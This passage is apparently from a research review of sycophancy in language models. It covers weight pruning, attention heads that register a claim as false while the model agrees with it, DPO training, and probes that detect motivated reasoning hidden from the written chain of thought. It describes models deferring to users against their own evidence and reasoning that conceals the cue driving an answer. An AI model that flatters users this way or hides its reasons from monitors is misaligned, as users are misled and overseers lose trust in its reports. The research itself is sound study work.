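Stronger evidence of a shared mechanism comes from a study that disabled parts of the model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deferring to a user's false claim is one case of something models do all the time, which is to revise an answer in the light of new text in the prompt. (Shapira also co-wrote the separate analysis of how RLHF amplifies sycophancy.)

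They first tested four recent commercial models (two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) on exam questions that the models could answer. The prompts attributed the same wrong answer to different sources. The models followed an expert or a textbook more often than the user, and the user more often than a friend of the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When a professor and the user backed different wrong answers, models that switched mostly sided with the professor. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. This is evidence that the models were not mainly seeking the user's approval, at least on factual questions.

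Opus 5 may look far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 simply because it holds its answers more strongly. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also adopted the suggestions of sources described as reliable only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The suggestion was right on half of the questions in this comparison. Within a single model, system prompts against sycophancy lowered both kinds of adoption together. The correlation was 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for two open models, where the mitigations also included steering.

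For the pruning experiment, Shapira and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 prompts per model on which the model had given in to a user, and estimated for each weight w how the loss ℓ on the sycophantic answer would change if they set that weight to zero:

predicted change in loss = −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

For example, if a weight is 0.2 and its derivative is −0.5, the predicted change from removing it is +0.1, so removing it should make the sycophantic answer less likely. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, ranked the rest, and zeroed the top 1,000, about one in ten million. The table shows how often each model gave the sycophantic answer on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions not used to choose the weights.

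| Form of pressure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording used to choose the weights | 58.9% | 39.0% | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Close paraphrases | 58.7% | 41.9% | 53.8% | 29.0% |
| More natural wording | 56.5% | 38.6% | 54.7% | 33.6% |
| User says they want a certain answer | 65.8% | 45.2% | 82.6% | 56.4% |
| Pushback after the model has answered | 83.0% | 50.6% | 35.6% | 13.6% |
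| User attaches an argument | 89.6% | 58.8% | 76.8% | 47.0% |

The reduction held under all six forms of pressure, and zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. Both models kept most of their accuracy on general tests, although Qwen lost 3.6 points on MMLU. On Llama, an instruction to be less sycophantic did better than pruning in several comparisons. It cut deference from 58.9% to 17.2% with the original wording, but also lowered MMLU accuracy from 57.0% to 35.9%.

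Deference stayed highest when the user attached an argument, both for Llama and for Qwen on the questions from the two datasets used to choose the weights. The exception is the pruned Qwen on OpenBookQA, where a user's stated wish had more effect. The arguments have almost no content. One is that the wording rules out the other choices, and another is that the relevant principle points to the user's option. But they are phrased as reasons, so a model that checks a user's message for reasons can wrongly treat them as evidence.

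The researchers then gave the pruned models claims from sources described as reliable, such as a professor known for sound judgment or a source that is right 90% of the time. The table shows how far, in log-odds, a claim moved the model towards the answer the claim named. For example, a shift of 2.2 raises an option's probability from 50% to 90%.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
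|---|---|---|---|---|
| User names a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User names the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source names a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source names the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The researchers pruned the models to make them defer less to mistaken users. But Llama lost only 35% of its response to users who were wrong, and 53% of its response to reliable sources that were right, whose corrections a good model should accept. Qwen did better, losing 42% of its response to wrong users and 25% of its response to reliable sources. Both models answered questions about a supplied passage almost as well as before, so they could still use information in the prompt, but they became less ready to accept a claim that contradicted their own answer.

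When the researchers repeated the selection with reliable sources in place of users, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave 70% to 85% of the same weights. Deferring to users and deferring to reliable sources therefore depend on many of the same weights, but far from all, which leaves some room for a method that removes one and spares the other. Pruning also did not consistently reduce flattering feedback or validation of users' personal views, which suggests that those forms of sycophancy work differently.

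The reliable sources in this study offer only their reputation as evidence, whereas the notes in the two-round test contain facts. The two studies used different interventions and reached the same main conclusion. When models yield less, they often update less too, so any report of a lower sycophancy rate should include an updating rate. The genuine-authority test of Epistemic Independence Training partly measured updating, but every expert in it was right.

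### The signal that a claim is wrong

A model that agrees with a false claim may fail to notice the error, or it may detect the error and agree anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues for the second explanation, based on twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one task, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In another, the model judges a plain statement as true or false. For every attention head, Pandey measured how much its output differed between right and wrong claims. Between 40% and 87% of the heads with the largest differences were the same in both tasks, even though the tasks used different questions.

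In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the 13 shared heads raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on plain statements stayed at about 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference and not knowledge. Not every model fits this pattern. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every mistaken user, and silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points. Its accuracy on plain statements was 50% before and after, no better than guessing, so this result can't show that knowledge survived.

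In the training experiment, Pandey used DPO to train Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 preference pairs, two for each trivia question. The preferred response corrected the user when the user's answer was wrong and agreed when it was right, so the models could not do well by always disagreeing. As a placebo, Pandey trained the same models on the same prompts with the preferred and rejected responses swapped at random. A linear probe trained to distinguish users who were right from users who were wrong was then tested on distinguishing true statements from false ones. The table gives its score (AUC).

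| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with mistaken users, before training | 28% | 52% |
| Agreement with mistaken users, after training | 2% | 28% |
| Probe score, untrained | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe score, after training against sycophancy | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe score, after placebo training | 0.843 | 0.676 |

Sycophancy fell by 93% in one model and 46% in the other, but the probe's score changed by at most 0.026, within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B shows a similar pattern, though without the controls. Agreement with mistaken users dropped from 39% to 3.5%, yet 51 of the 72 top attention heads were still shared by both tasks, down from 57. Removing the sycophancy direction from the activations raised agreement by 27 points in the newer model and 10.5 in the older one.

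This is good evidence that the model still has the information that a claim is false, and that training changed how the model uses it. The result is consistent with a model that used to agree despite this information and now acts on it, which would make its answers more honest. It also suggests that the improvement may be fragile, because later training or an unusual prompt could make the model agree with false claims again. Tang and Khanna brought false agreement back with only ten training steps.

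The result can't show that the model has become honest. The probe measures what the activations contain, not why the model answers as it does, so it would give the same reading for a model that had only learned to say no when a user asks "Am I correct?" The balanced training data make that explanation less likely, but the sycophancy rates cover only users who were wrong. Pandey uses "lying" to mean a pattern in the activations that separates true from false statements and makes no claim about intent, so "know" in the title implies more than the experiment measures. The probe is also too weak to use as a lie detector, which Pandey thinks would need a score of about 0.9. The tests use single questions with short answers, so they don't cover arguments that a model builds to support a user's mistake.

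### Rationalization that the text hides

Reading a model's argument is often not enough to detect bias or feigned independence, because biased reasoning can be coherent and feigned independence can look real. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to detect such cases from the model's activations. They call it *motivated reasoning* when a model switches to the answer a cue favours and then justifies it.

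They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B questions with and without a cue. The cue was an expert's suggestion, a planted answer that looked like the model's own, or a tag in the prompt that marked an option as correct. They pointed the cue at each option in turn and sorted the responses into three groups:

- *motivated*, if the model chose the cue's option only when the cue was there
- *aligned*, if it chose that option with or without the cue
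- *resistant*, if it kept a different answer in spite of the cue

They kept only responses whose reasoning did not mention the cue, according to a keyword filter, and trained nonlinear probes to predict the group from the residual stream. These probes did better here than linear ones.

Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated cases from all others with an AUC between 65% and 82%, depending on the model, question set and cue. This is clearly better than guessing but would still produce many false alarms. After the reasoning, resistant cases are easy to identify from the answer, so the task is to tell motivated cases from aligned ones. For comparison, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, read the prompt, reasoning and answer and made the same judgment. Probes applied after the reasoning did much better than GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma and somewhat better for Llama,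 while probes applied before the reasoning only matched it. A stronger monitor might close some of the gap.

A related probe predicted which option the cue had favoured. At the end of the reasoning, it was right in more than 86% of cases for Qwen and Gemma, where chance is 20% to 25%, even though the reasoning never mentioned the cue. In one example with Qwen, where the cue was an expert's suggestion, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance in the middle and rose to 95% by the end. The model seems to return to the cue as it settles on an answer.

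These results don't prove that the probes detect rationalization itself. A probe could get the same result by detecting whether the cue's option matches the answer the model was already leaning towards, which would predict a switch without any information about how the model argues for it. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes use and whether those features play a causal role. Their motivated group also includes switches to the right answer, some of which may be reasonable responses to an expert.

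Mirtaheri and Belkin tested models as their developers had released them, with no further training against sycophancy. The closest results on trained models come from probes. Pandey's probe detected whether a claim was true, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* showed that a newly fitted probe could still detect sycophancy after DPO had kept it from rising. Neither study tested whether the trained model's reasoning was a justification for an answer it had already taken from the user.

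That question matters most for consistency training, because Imran and colleagues found that BCT makes models mention a cue less often when the cue still changes their answers. Researchers could test this with the same probes. The labels come from comparing a model's answers with and without the cue, so researchers could produce them for a trained model without relying on its stated reasoning. But after BCT reduced the effect of a user's suggestion on GPT-3.5 to 3 percentage points, 1,000 questions with the suggestion would have produced only about 30 wrong answers because of it. Researchers would also have to fit a new probe to the trained model.
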